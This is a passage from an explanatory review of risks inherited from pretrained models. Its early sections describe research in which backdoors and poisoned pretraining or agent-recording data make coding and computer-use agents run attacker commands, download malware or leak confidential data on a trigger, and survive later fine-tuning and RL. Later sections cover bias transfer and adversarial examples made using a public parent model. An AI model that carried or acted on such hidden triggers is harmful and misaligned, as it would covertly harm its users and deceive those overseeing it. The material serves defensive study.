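SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoor at every size, and RL removed almost none of what remained. The attacker could make the backdoor much more durable by training it further before release to increase its strength and compatibility, as defined in the previous section. This raised final success on the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 76%, the attacker's best result among the three models. The gain was smaller in the other two.

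The training settings may explain why RL had so little effect. RL used at most a hundredth of SFT's learning rate and a twentieth as many updates, so it probably changed the weights much less. The reward also never penalised the backdoor, because the builder's tasks did not contain the trigger. A longer or more aggressive run might have had more effect, and Zhan and colleagues leave that question open. But the finding agrees with Sleeper Agents, where backdoors that inserted security flaws into code survived RL safety training, and with the work on web agents described below.

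RL may even strengthen a backdoor. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible place in the session, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during RL, and the strengthened backdoor's rate in the 7-billion-weight model rose from 34% to 42%. With 100 test cases, differences of that size could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70%, in an earlier version of the experiment with the 7-billion-weight model, is less likely to be chance. Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise in one of their own tests and suggested that it could be noise, or that the model could have become more capable in general and so better at the malicious task as well.

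The earlier version, with the overlapping data mentioned in the previous section, also suggests that the survival rates are only rough. In that version, the ordinary backdoor in the smallest model had a survival rate of 49% after SFT instead of 8%, even though only two complete session records appeared in both the data used to plant the backdoor and the builder's data. The difference might come from shared programming tasks or from variation between training runs. Either way, a builder who repeated the recipe could get a rate far from the one in the table.

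A backdoor with a low success rate can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 7% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is about 90%. An attacker who can put the trigger into a popular code repository might get many more attempts. The backdoor would also rarely activate in normal use. The agents never issued the attacker's command in the 100 matching sessions without a trigger, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 3%.

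### What planting a backdoor does to the model

The backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model made it much worse at fixing software. Zhan and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The clean model solved 101, while the model with the ordinary backdoor solved 20 before the builder's SFT and RL and 14 after. Anyone who ran the benchmark and compared the result with the original model's score would have seen that something was badly wrong with the checkpoint, but not that the cause was a backdoor.

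The results don't show whether the smaller models suffered a similar loss, because their clean versions solved none of the problems. The backdoored versions solved 8 and 13, presumably because the training examples used to plant the backdoor also included normal agent behaviour.

The backdoor itself may not have caused the damage in the largest model. Planting it took 1,000 updates to all the weights on a fairly narrow set of examples, and the same amount of training without any trigger might also have hurt the model. The builder's SFT recipe may also have been a poor fit. Training loss fell below 0.03 while the number of solved problems went down, which often means a model is memorising its examples.

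In other experiments, the loss of performance on clean inputs varied widely. It was most obvious in Kurita and colleagues' spam filter. The ordinary backdoor let 97.1% of triggered spam through, but the filter's score on clean email, which combines missed spam and false alarms, fell from 99.0 to 41.0. A more careful version of the backdoor kept the score at 98.8 but let only 57.8% of triggered spam through. On film reviews, the ordinary backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and worked every time.

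With the persistent backdoor, Cui and colleagues' largest model scored 41% in mathematics after fine-tuning, compared with 58.9% for one without a backdoor. The loss probably had more to do with that particular training run than with the backdoor, because the backdoored model scored 58.2% when they reversed the order of the two training rounds.

A sharp fall in ability is a good reason to reject a checkpoint, but normal ability is poor evidence that it has no backdoor, because an attacker can test several versions and publish only one that performs well.

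### Poison that enters before the parent is published

The attacker in these experiments controls the parent checkpoint. But an honest developer can also publish a model with a backdoor if someone has tampered with its training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. They replaced up to 0.1% of the text with poisoned documents. Then, using only clean data, they turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

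The clean training had three stages: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in an ordinary request from that company's staff. Either trigger made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

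With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-weight model succeeded 92.0% of the time after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The backdoor hardly showed before SFT, because the model did not learn the format of a conversation until then. As with latent backdoors, the builder's own training made the attack usable, so testing only the parent would have made it look safe.

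These rates aren't comparable with those for Zhan's coding agents, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. A rate of 92.7% could therefore mean that the attack works about 8% of the time on every prompt, or that it works every time on 92.7% of prompts and never on the rest. They reasonably chose this measure because a deployed agent processes many inputs and an attacker may need only one success, but in nearly every case it makes the backdoor look stronger than a single-try test would.

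In Hu and colleagues' tests, attack success rose with model size. For the file-path trigger, it was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Zhan's results show no such trend, and Cui's ordinary backdoors did worse in the two larger models. The researchers planted their backdoors at different stages, and none of Hu's models had more than 4 billion weights, so it would be premature to extend the trend to the much larger models that most people use.

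The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only one token in 200,000 came from the attacker, which is about 500,000 tokens in all, the length of a few novels. Poisoning did not lower general benchmark scores, which after pretraining averaged 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-weight models and 58.3% for the clean one. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained on clean text never issued it, even with the trigger.

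An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the data that builders collect for fine-tuning. Many builders now have a strong model carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, record what it does and train a cheaper model on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this process with hidden instructions in one of the websites or tools. The strong model follows the instructions, the recording goes into the training set, and the cheaper model learns to misbehave when similar text appears in its input. The attacker never edits the dataset or the checkpoint directly. In one test, this produced 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000.

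Boisvert and colleagues also tried poisoning the fine-tuning data directly and supplying a parent model that already had a backdoor. All of these routes worked on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. RL that rewarded agents for completing tasks improved their performance but did not remove the backdoor, as in Zhan's experiments.

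Fine-tuning an inherited model on one's own data to clean it may weaken an old backdoor but add a new one if the recordings come from websites that an attacker can edit.

### From experiments to released models

In all of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The results show that a backdoor in a parent model's weights can reach a finished product, sometimes at nearly full strength. They do not show how often this happens, or whether an attacker has ever hidden a backdoor in the weights of a widely used public checkpoint. A long record of normal use would not rule out a backdoor in a particular model, because users who never encounter the trigger would not notice it.

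## Learned biases that carry over, and when new data corrects them

A fine-tuned model can inherit a bias that nobody introduced deliberately, such as an association of surgeons with men. Researchers call this bias transfer and disagree about how much it matters. Some think the biases come mostly from the pretrained checkpoint, which would leave the checkpoint's publisher to fix them, while others think the builder's fine-tuning data determine them. Experiments support each position under different conditions.

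### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues started with an artificial bias because they could control it exactly. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures. Dogs make up 118 of its 1,000 categories. They left the labels correct, whereas a backdoor attacker would also have changed them. The square was therefore a real clue that a picture showed a dog, and a model trained on these pictures learned to use it.

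They then adapted the model to other tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft or food, using training pictures without any squares. To measure the bias, they added the square to the test pictures that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. Pasting anything onto a picture causes some errors, so they repeated the test with models whose parent was trained without the square. Models with the biased parent made more errors than those with the clean one on every kind of target task, though the difference was smaller with full fine-tuning than with fixed-feature transfer.

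The researchers next tested whether a careful builder could remove the bias. They added the square to the builder's training pictures at random, so that it no longer indicated the category. Full fine-tuning on these pictures corrected the bias, but fixed-feature transfer did not fully correct it. Presumably, some frozen features responded both to the square and to something the task needed, so the new last layer could not ignore the square without also losing the useful information.

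### Biases from ordinary photographs

Salman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias than the yellow square, using photographs of cats and dogs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained one parent on pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats, and another on pictures without people. They then fine-tuned both on 485 new pictures of each animal, also without people. The model from the biased parent was still highly sensitive to people and tended to answer "dog" when a picture contained a person, whether fine-tuning had trained one layer or all of them. As in the earlier linear example, the new data contained nothing that could correct the association.

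A third experiment trained models to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The biased parent learned from 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 4,000 young women and 1,000 old women, so being male predicted being old. A comparison parent learned from 2,500 of each. The researchers fine-tuned both parents on 10,000 other faces, half of them old and half young within each sex. Men made up none of these faces in one version, 20% in another and 50% in the last. In every version, and with both kinds of fine-tuning, the model from the biased parent relied on gender more than the model from the balanced parent.

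This result is harder to explain than the one with dogs and people. The shortcut did not work on the evenly split faces, and full fine-tuning could have changed any weight, yet some of the bias remained. A bias based on gender may be harder to remove than one based on a yellow square because gender affects the whole face and the parent model had learned to judge age and gender together. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

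In all these cases the researchers had created or exaggerated the bias, but their last experiment used ordinary ImageNet models. Such a model tends to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a round yellow shape, and "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. The researchers fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with no category for balls or fences. When they overlaid the yellow shape or the chain pattern on the test pictures, the fine-tuned model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, with both kinds of fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected, so the sensitivity must have come from the pretrained model and not from any likeness between, say, a fence and a truck. The same cues also affected models that classify birds and indoor and outdoor scenes.

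The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence that biases carry over without anyone planting them, since ImageNet was for years the usual starting point for image models. It gives little indication of how often such a model would make mistakes in use, because few photographs have a chain pattern over the whole frame.

### Correcting the bias with new images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fine-tuned models inherit biases from pretrained models, but that modest changes to the fine-tuning data can often correct them. They fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50 image models.

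To see how often inheritance happens, the researchers trained one parent to tell men from women in CelebA, which should give it strong features for gender. Three comparison parents learned to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. The researchers then used each parent to make detectors for 11 other attributes, with 1,024 pictures per detector. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often a detector reports an attribute that is not there.

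For seven of the 11 attributes, detectors built from the gender-trained parent were no more biased than those built from the comparison parents. They were more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. How closely an attribute correlated with gender in the builder's data helped predict whether it would be affected. So did how hard the attribute was to see compared with gender, since a model is more likely to rely on a shortcut when the real evidence is faint. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates came from 22 observations and are imprecise. The estimate for correlation was 2.19, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

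The amount of training data also mattered. With about 512 training pictures, the earrings detector was equally biased whichever parent model it came from. The detector for eyebags, which are harder to see, needed about 4,096 pictures to reach that point.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias in smaller datasets. In their eyebags task, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in both the training and test pictures. The researchers changed this share only in the training pictures, either by substituting new pictures or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones. The table shows the results for MoCo, a parent trained on unlabelled images. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a face with eyebags than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

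| Women's share of training faces with eyebags | Method | AUC | Extra false positives for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No change | 0.88 | 46 percentage points |
| 30% | New pictures | 0.88 | 27 |
| 40% | New pictures | 0.85 | 5 |
| 30% | Reweighting | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | Reweighting | 0.86 | 17 |

Shifting the training data by 10 percentage points removed about two-fifths of the gap without reducing accuracy, and shifting it by 20 removed most of the gap but reduced accuracy slightly. Reweighting needs no new pictures, but it was less effective. With only 128 training pictures, the builder had to change the mixture more.

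The method also worked for chairs in MS-COCO photographs, where it cut the gap from 2.4 percentage points to 0.2 without lowering the AUC of 0.84. This result is weaker evidence than the eyebags result because the original gap was small and the results for different mixtures were noisier than with CelebA.

A parent can also be biased because its training data included too little of something. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in rich and poor homes around the world. Most of ImageNet's pictures come from wealthier countries. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from MS-COCO, an ImageNet parent recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street objects. A parent trained on a more geographically varied collection reached 13.1% with the same 128 pictures. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, about 13 more Dollar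 Street pictures, increased the ImageNet parent's score to 21.7%.

A dozen well-chosen pictures therefore helped more than a better parent did. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the extra pictures would presumably have helped the better parent too. Even 21.7% is a poor score with five guesses per picture. On CelebA the correction was less reliable. When the parent had not been trained on one of two variants of an attribute, such as brown or blond hair, raising the missing variant's share from 10% to 30% made up for the gap in six of 12 cases with 128 pictures and eight of 12 with 1,024.

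Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman's team reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square, where training every layer made the correction work, but not the CelebA faces, where the bias remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures, more than twice as many as the eyebags detector needed. The two teams also used different networks and training settings. The difference between their pretrained models might matter more. Salman's had already learned the builder's exact task with the shortcut built in, while Wang's had learned only to recognise gender. Neither paper settles why the results differ, but a builder who starts from a model already trained for a similar purpose should probably expect more trouble than Wang and Russakovsky's figures suggest.

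### Repaired parents and biased text

Much of the early work on language models examined whether repairing the parent was worthwhile. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) repaired RoBERTa while training it on one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further precautions. One bias they studied was the tendency of hate speech detectors to flag harmless sentences that mention certain groups, such as "I am a Muslim".

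Their repair penalised the model for relying on the names of groups. For each group name in a sentence, they measured how much the model's prediction changed when they removed the name, squared that change and added it to the training loss. They then discarded the last layer and fine-tuned the rest on new data. The new data came from either Gab, a social network, or Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the repair had used data from the other.

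The table compares the repaired parent with three alternatives. The first measure adds up the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The second is the share of harmless New York Times sentences, each mentioning a group, that the detector let through.

| Builder's data and measure | Ordinary parent | Parent with extra training but no repair | Repaired parent | Repair during the builder's own training |
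|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront, differences between groups | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Stormfront, harmless sentences let through | 73% | 77% | 81% | 84% |
| Gab, differences between groups | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, harmless sentences let through | 72% | 67% | 75% | 81% |

The repair carried over, but it was weaker than a repair made during the builder's own training. On the first measure, most of the gain came from the extra training on a related task, not from the repair itself. The percentages for harmless sentences varied by as much as ten or eleven points between runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

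Jin and colleagues had mixed results elsewhere. For bias against African American English, repairing the parent worked better than repair during the builder's own training, which did not help. For gender stereotypes in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, starting from a repaired parent gave a more biased model than starting from plain RoBERTa, because the extra training had itself added bias. Repairing several biases at once was unstable. Freezing the repaired layers, which should have protected the repair, usually made both accuracy and bias worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the task properly and relies on crude cues instead.

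Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also used RoBERTa. One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, choosing from 28, and the other was to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic. The biographies had no pronouns, but the model still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones, because other words indicated their gender.

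To separate the parent's contribution from that of the builder's data, Steed and colleagues changed each in turn. They added random noise to the parent's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They also used a method called SentDebias, which finds the directions in which the embeddings for groups differ and subtracts them:

new h = h − γ (⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k)

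Here h is an embedding, the v's are the directions to remove, and γ sets the strength, normally 1. Finally, they replaced the parent with an untrained network with random weights.

The results for biographies hardly changed. SentDebias reduced the parent's measured bias, but the surgeons' ratio stayed at 1.3. Even at a strength of 50, the fine-tuned model's biases across the occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated model. The random network reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for RoBERTa, and its biases correlated at 0.93 with RoBERTa's. The builder's 400,000 biographies were therefore enough to teach nearly the same pattern of bias to a model that had inherited nothing.

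The correlation was lower for toxic comments, at 0.64, and removing the pretraining did reduce the typical bias a little, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay". The random network was only 67.4% accurate on this task, so its errors are a less useful comparison.

Jin's and Steed's results conflict less than their titles imply. Jin's repair trained the whole model to classify text without relying on group names, which is close to the task the builder then fine-tuned it for. SentDebias only edits the embeddings, and several hundred thousand biased examples can easily teach the model the same association again in another way. Jin and colleagues also found that the gradient of the model's reliance on group names was small after their repair, so early fine-tuning was unlikely to restore that reliance.

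### Why a parent's bias score can mislead

Steed and colleagues scored the parent's bias with short sentences of the form "she is a surgeon". They compared how much more likely each pronoun became when the sentence named the occupation:

score = log(p_she / q_she) − log(p_he / q_he)

where p is the probability with the occupation named and q is the probability with it hidden. If the word "nurse" made "she" twice as likely and "he" half as likely, the score would be log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Researchers call this an intrinsic measure because it needs only the parent. A task-level, or extrinsic, measure looks at what the finished model does, such as how often it misses female surgeons.

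The pretrained model's bias score had a correlation of 0.43 with the fine-tuned model's bias across occupations, and 0.59 for toxic comments. But lowering the pretrained model's score with SentDebias did not change the fine-tuned model's bias. The correlation probably arises because both models learn from similar text. For example, most online writing about nurses is about women, and this pattern appears in both RoBERTa's pretraining data and the data a builder later collects for fine-tuning. The two models can therefore have similar biases even if neither influences the other.

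Steed and colleagues checked this with a regression that predicted the finished model's bias from the parent's score and the make-up of the builder's data. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct answers for women to correct answers for men. A change of 0.3 in the parent's score, about as much as SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The parent mattered more for toxic comments, where a typical difference in its score was associated with a 3.7% change in false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10% change in the share of toxic comments among those that mention a group.

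Changing the make-up of the data also did little to correct the biases. When Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies so that each occupation had as many women as men, the biases hardly moved, with a correlation of 0.94 before and after. Equal numbers do not change how people write about male and female surgeons. Like the parent's score, the share of women had predicted the bias without being its main cause.

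The effect of pretraining became clear when the researchers removed every comment that mentioned certain groups from the toxicity data and fine-tuned again. RoBERTa kept its old pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93, whereas a network without pretraining lost its pattern entirely. RoBERTa's false positives did become somewhat rarer, but it still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the word had so often appeared as an insult in its pretraining data. Removing the mentions had also removed the only examples that could have corrected this association.

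An average bias score can also hide large differences between models. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten language models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training. Their overall scores on one test of stereotypes differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. Which model scored as fairest also depended on the test.

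### Newer language models

RoBERTa has at most a few hundred million weights and does one narrow task at a time. Current models are far larger and have usually been trained as general assistants before a builder receives them. The newer studies mostly find that biases from pretraining survive this assistant training.

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints from several model families, the largest with 13 billion weights. They gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence was assigned a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias toward stereotypes appeared in the first 6.82% of pretraining, while the model was learning the basics of the language. The bias then stayed roughly level through SFT, preference training and RL.

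They also tested where in the network the preference arises. They scrambled the model's representation of the word naming the group, which weakened the preference, then restored the original internal values at one position and layer at a time. The preference came back at the same positions and layers before and after assistant training. Values copied from the pretrained model into its assistant version, or the other way round, restored it about as well as a model's own. Assistant training seems to have kept the mechanism behind the bias and slightly changed its strength. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

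*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the effect of the parent from that of the new data more directly. The researchers fine-tuned two parents, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instruction data, training every combination three times with adapters. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same parent resembled each other more than models trained on the same data did. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fall into groups, grouping by parent scored 0.104, by data 0.028, and at random 0.014.

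The parent mattered more, but the grouping was still weak at 0.104, and much of the variation had some other source. An adapter might preserve more of the parent than full fine-tuning would, so Itzhak and colleagues checked fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by others. Those also grouped by parent.

Testing the parent can miss such biases. In one test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the pretrained OLMo and T5 models both scored close to zero. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their parent. The parent had influenced a bias that it did not yet show, much as a latent backdoor is completed only by the builder's training.

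Many builders adapt a model with prompts alone. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they compared how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". They did this for both the model's raw predictions and its answers to prompts, and the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

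They argue that earlier studies missed bias transfer because they scored the parent and the product with different tests. That is a fair criticism of studies that only compared scores, but it doesn't explain Steed's random network, which had no pretrained parent to score and still ended up with RoBERTa's biases. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so a high correlation is much less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning.

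Correlation also measures only the pattern of a bias. If a model's bias were 40 points for carpenters, −40 for nurses and −10 for cooks, and training cut these to 20, −20 and −5, the correlation would be 1 although the bias had halved. Instruction training had a similar but smaller effect on Mistral, whose average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% with a correlation of 0.99. Falcon's fell only from 30.9% to 29.5%. Example answers in the prompt could reduce bias more. With 100 examples that went against the stereotypes, chosen to cover the most biased occupations most often, the smaller Llama model's bias dropped from 27.8% to 15.1%, while the correlation stayed above 0.9.

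Instructions to be fair were less reliable. Two methods that asked the smaller Llama model to reconsider its answer left it slightly more biased. A method that first replaced the occupations with neutral placeholders cut that model's bias from about 27% to 5.7%, but it barely changed the pattern in Mistral or Falcon. Bias was also much higher on ambiguous sentences. When prompted without examples, the smaller Llama model had a bias of 48.7% on these sentences and 7.3% on those where the grammar determined the answer.

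Other work finds that assistant training changes biases substantially. According to the review in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), pretrained models are often fairly neutral on politics, while their instruction-tuned versions lean left. Instruction-tuned models also favour female and Black job applicants and disadvantage applicants with disabilities, and these effects are much weaker before instruction tuning.

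The disagreement may come largely from the tests. Yahia and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model finds more probable. Choosing an applicant is closer to what assistant training teaches, so training would plausibly change those choices more. The same review describes models that show little open prejudice when a prompt states a person's race but considerable prejudice when the person writes in African American English, especially after training on human feedback. A model can learn to give better answers to explicit questions about race while keeping the associations it learned earlier.

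A builder who downloads an assistant model inherits biases from its earlier training. The model's political lean may come from the publisher's assistant training, and its occupational stereotypes may come from pretraining.

### When the parent decides and when the data do

Whether an inherited bias survives depends mostly on whether the builder's data contain the biased association, contradict it or leave it out. If the data leave it out, the parent model's bias tends to survive, as it did with the people in the dog pictures and with RoBERTa after the deletions. If the data contain a strong version of the same bias, the choice of parent makes little difference, because any model would learn the bias from them. Data that contradict the bias can correct it if there are enough examples and the builder trains the layers that hold it. Even then, the model is more likely to keep using the biased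 association when the signal for the task is faint or ambiguous.

Suppose the insurer from the first section finds that its model writes colder letters to customers with foreign names. If few of its training letters were to such customers, the coldness probably comes from the parent, and the insurer should train on more good letters to them. Deleting the few it has would make things worse. If its own staff wrote colder letters to those customers, a fairer parent would not help for long, and the insurer would have to rewrite or replace those letters.

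A company can adapt Steed's comparison with a random network to find out whether the coldness comes from the parent or the letters. It cannot train a useful letter writer from scratch, but it can fine-tune a second parent from another publisher on the same letters. If only one of the two fine-tuned models writes cold letters, its parent is the likely source. If both do, the letters are the first thing to check, but both parents could also have the same bias, because their publishers may have trained on much the same web pages.

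The best evidence that rebalancing works comes from the image experiments, which used networks that are small by current standards. None of the newer language studies fine-tunes a large model on deliberately rebalanced data. They do confirm that general assistant training leaves many stereotypes roughly unchanged, even though it usually involves far more data than a single builder has. Fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary claims letters that haven't been rebalanced is unlikely to reduce those stereotypes any further.

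## Adversarial inputs that fool a parent model and its descendants

An attacker who can't access the weights of a private fine-tuned model can still fool it with adversarial examples made using its public parent, as in the bird example from the first section. This works if the fine-tuned model still processes inputs much as its parent did.

### How a public parent exposes a private model

In fixed-feature transfer, the builder keeps the part of a pretrained image classifier that turns a picture into features and replaces only the head, which turns those features into an answer. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of one person, too slightly for anyone to notice, so that it produces the same features as a photograph of someone else. The new head must give both photographs the same answer because the features are its only input. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the new head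 or the data used to train it.

A small alteration rarely matches the features exactly, but a close match may be enough. If g is linear with weights w, changing x to x′ changes the score by w·(f(x′) − f(x)), so a big shift in the features will usually shift the score. Full fine-tuning also changes f, so the attack then depends on whether x′ shifts the new features as it did the old ones.

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) was the first extensive study of this problem. The attacker in the study knew the parent model and which of its layers the builder had frozen, but not the fine-tuned weights or the training data. The table shows how often altered pictures led the fine-tuned model to give the answer the attacker wanted, and how often they led it to give any wrong answer.

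| Task | Layers frozen | Attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 65 faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognise 1,000 irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognise 43 traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Recognise 102 kinds of flower | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked less well when the builder had trained more layers. The tasks also differed in other ways, including how much the attacker could alter a picture, so the table alone doesn't prove that freezing was the cause. A test on the traffic-sign model gives stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues matched features at different depths, the attack worked best at the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and less well at deeper layers, which fine-tuning had changed. The 100% success rate for irises is weaker evidence, because that model was so sensitive to noise that attacks on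 any layer made it fail.

Ordinary adversarial examples rarely transferred to the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues used a strong existing method to make the parent misclassify pictures, and fewer than 0.3% of those pictures fooled the fine-tuned models. The method pushes a picture across the parent's boundary between two categories, but that boundary depends on the last layer, which the builder discards. A builder who tested only such examples would wrongly conclude that the model had inherited no weakness.

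Training every layer is not always practical because it can reduce accuracy. The face model was 98.55% accurate with only its last layer trained and 75.85% accurate with full fine-tuning. With 50 photographs of each person instead of 90, freezing two fewer layers cut accuracy from 97.69% to 19.1%. Developers with little data therefore have good reason to train only the last layer, even though this leaves their models most exposed to adversarial inputs that fool the parent.

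### Comparison with models trained from scratch

A fine-tuned model might be fragile only because all image models are. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuned ResNet-18 models with others trained from scratch on the same seven datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then on pictures altered by an attacker with full access to the model being tested.

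| Dataset | From scratch | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% → 40.23% | 89.78% → 15.70% | 86.45% → 3.38% |
| Flowers | 61.29% → 55.96% | 91.98% → 27.86% | 87.98% → 8.23% |
| Food | 74.52% → 28.24% | 78.93% → 22.30% | 58.59% → 0.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% → 57.33% | 95.54% → 1.34% | 78.48% → 0.00% |

Pretraining raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 percentage points but removed nearly all resistance to adversarial inputs. It improved accuracy much more on the pets and flowers datasets, where a developer might reasonably accept the vulnerability.

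The models trained from scratch were not very robust either. Under a stronger attack with alterations of the same size, their accuracy fell to between 2.45% and 18.61% on the six photographic datasets. The fine-tuned models usually did even worse. Across four further attack settings and seven datasets, the model trained from scratch did better in 26 of 28 comparisons.

These results show that fine-tuned models are more fragile, but the cause could be fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Sang and colleagues therefore made a single disruptive pattern using only the ImageNet parent and added it to the test pictures for each task. The pattern clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but had little effect on models trained from scratch. Since both kinds of model had learned the same task, the difference suggests that the fine-tuned models inherited the weakness through the parent's weights.

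Fine-tuned models probably inherit this fragility because the parent relies partly on faint patterns that help it classify pictures but mean nothing to a person, and fine-tuning keeps these patterns because they also help with the new task. The models were generally more fragile when the new pictures were less like ImageNet's, and less fragile when the network was larger. On average, an attack removed 81% of ResNet-18's accuracy and 69% of the accuracy of a network eleven times its size.

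### How much an attacker needs to know

Wang's attacker knew how the builder had fine-tuned the model. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps an attacker. They trained 352 models from 21 families of public image parents, all pretrained without human labels. They added either one or three new layers and trained either every weight or only the new layers, which gave four tuning techniques. They applied each technique to four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers. These combinations account for 336 models, and the other 16 were probably a second set trained for a test described below.

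The researchers attacked each model in turn with inputs prepared on other models from the same parent, which stood in for substitutes an attacker might train. Some substitutes shared the target's dataset but not its tuning technique, and others shared the technique but not the dataset. This gave about 20,000 comparisons. The researchers also tried a simpler attack that used only the public parent and altered each picture to move its features away from their original values.

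For attacks through substitute models, the most useful thing to know was whether the builder had trained every weight, followed by the dataset used and then the number of new layers. Substitutes worked almost as well as attacks with full access when the parent was frozen, but much less well when the builder had trained every weight. The simpler attack did better than nearly all the substitutes, however the builder had tuned the target. This goes further than Wang's results, in which full fine-tuning gave considerable protection, although more than a third of the altered flower pictures still caused some error.

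In a test by Arakelyan and colleagues, attackers who already had the parent's weights gained little from also learning the target's training data and settings. The test used one parent, a ResNet-50, and pairs of models fine-tuned from it that differed only in batch size. The researchers attacked one model in each pair using adversarial inputs made with the other, then using inputs made with the parent alone. The parent-only attack was on average at least as effective. They conclude that knowing the parent's weights is about as useful as knowing everything about the target except its weights, but the test doesn't compare the two separately, because the better-informed attacker also had the parent's weights.

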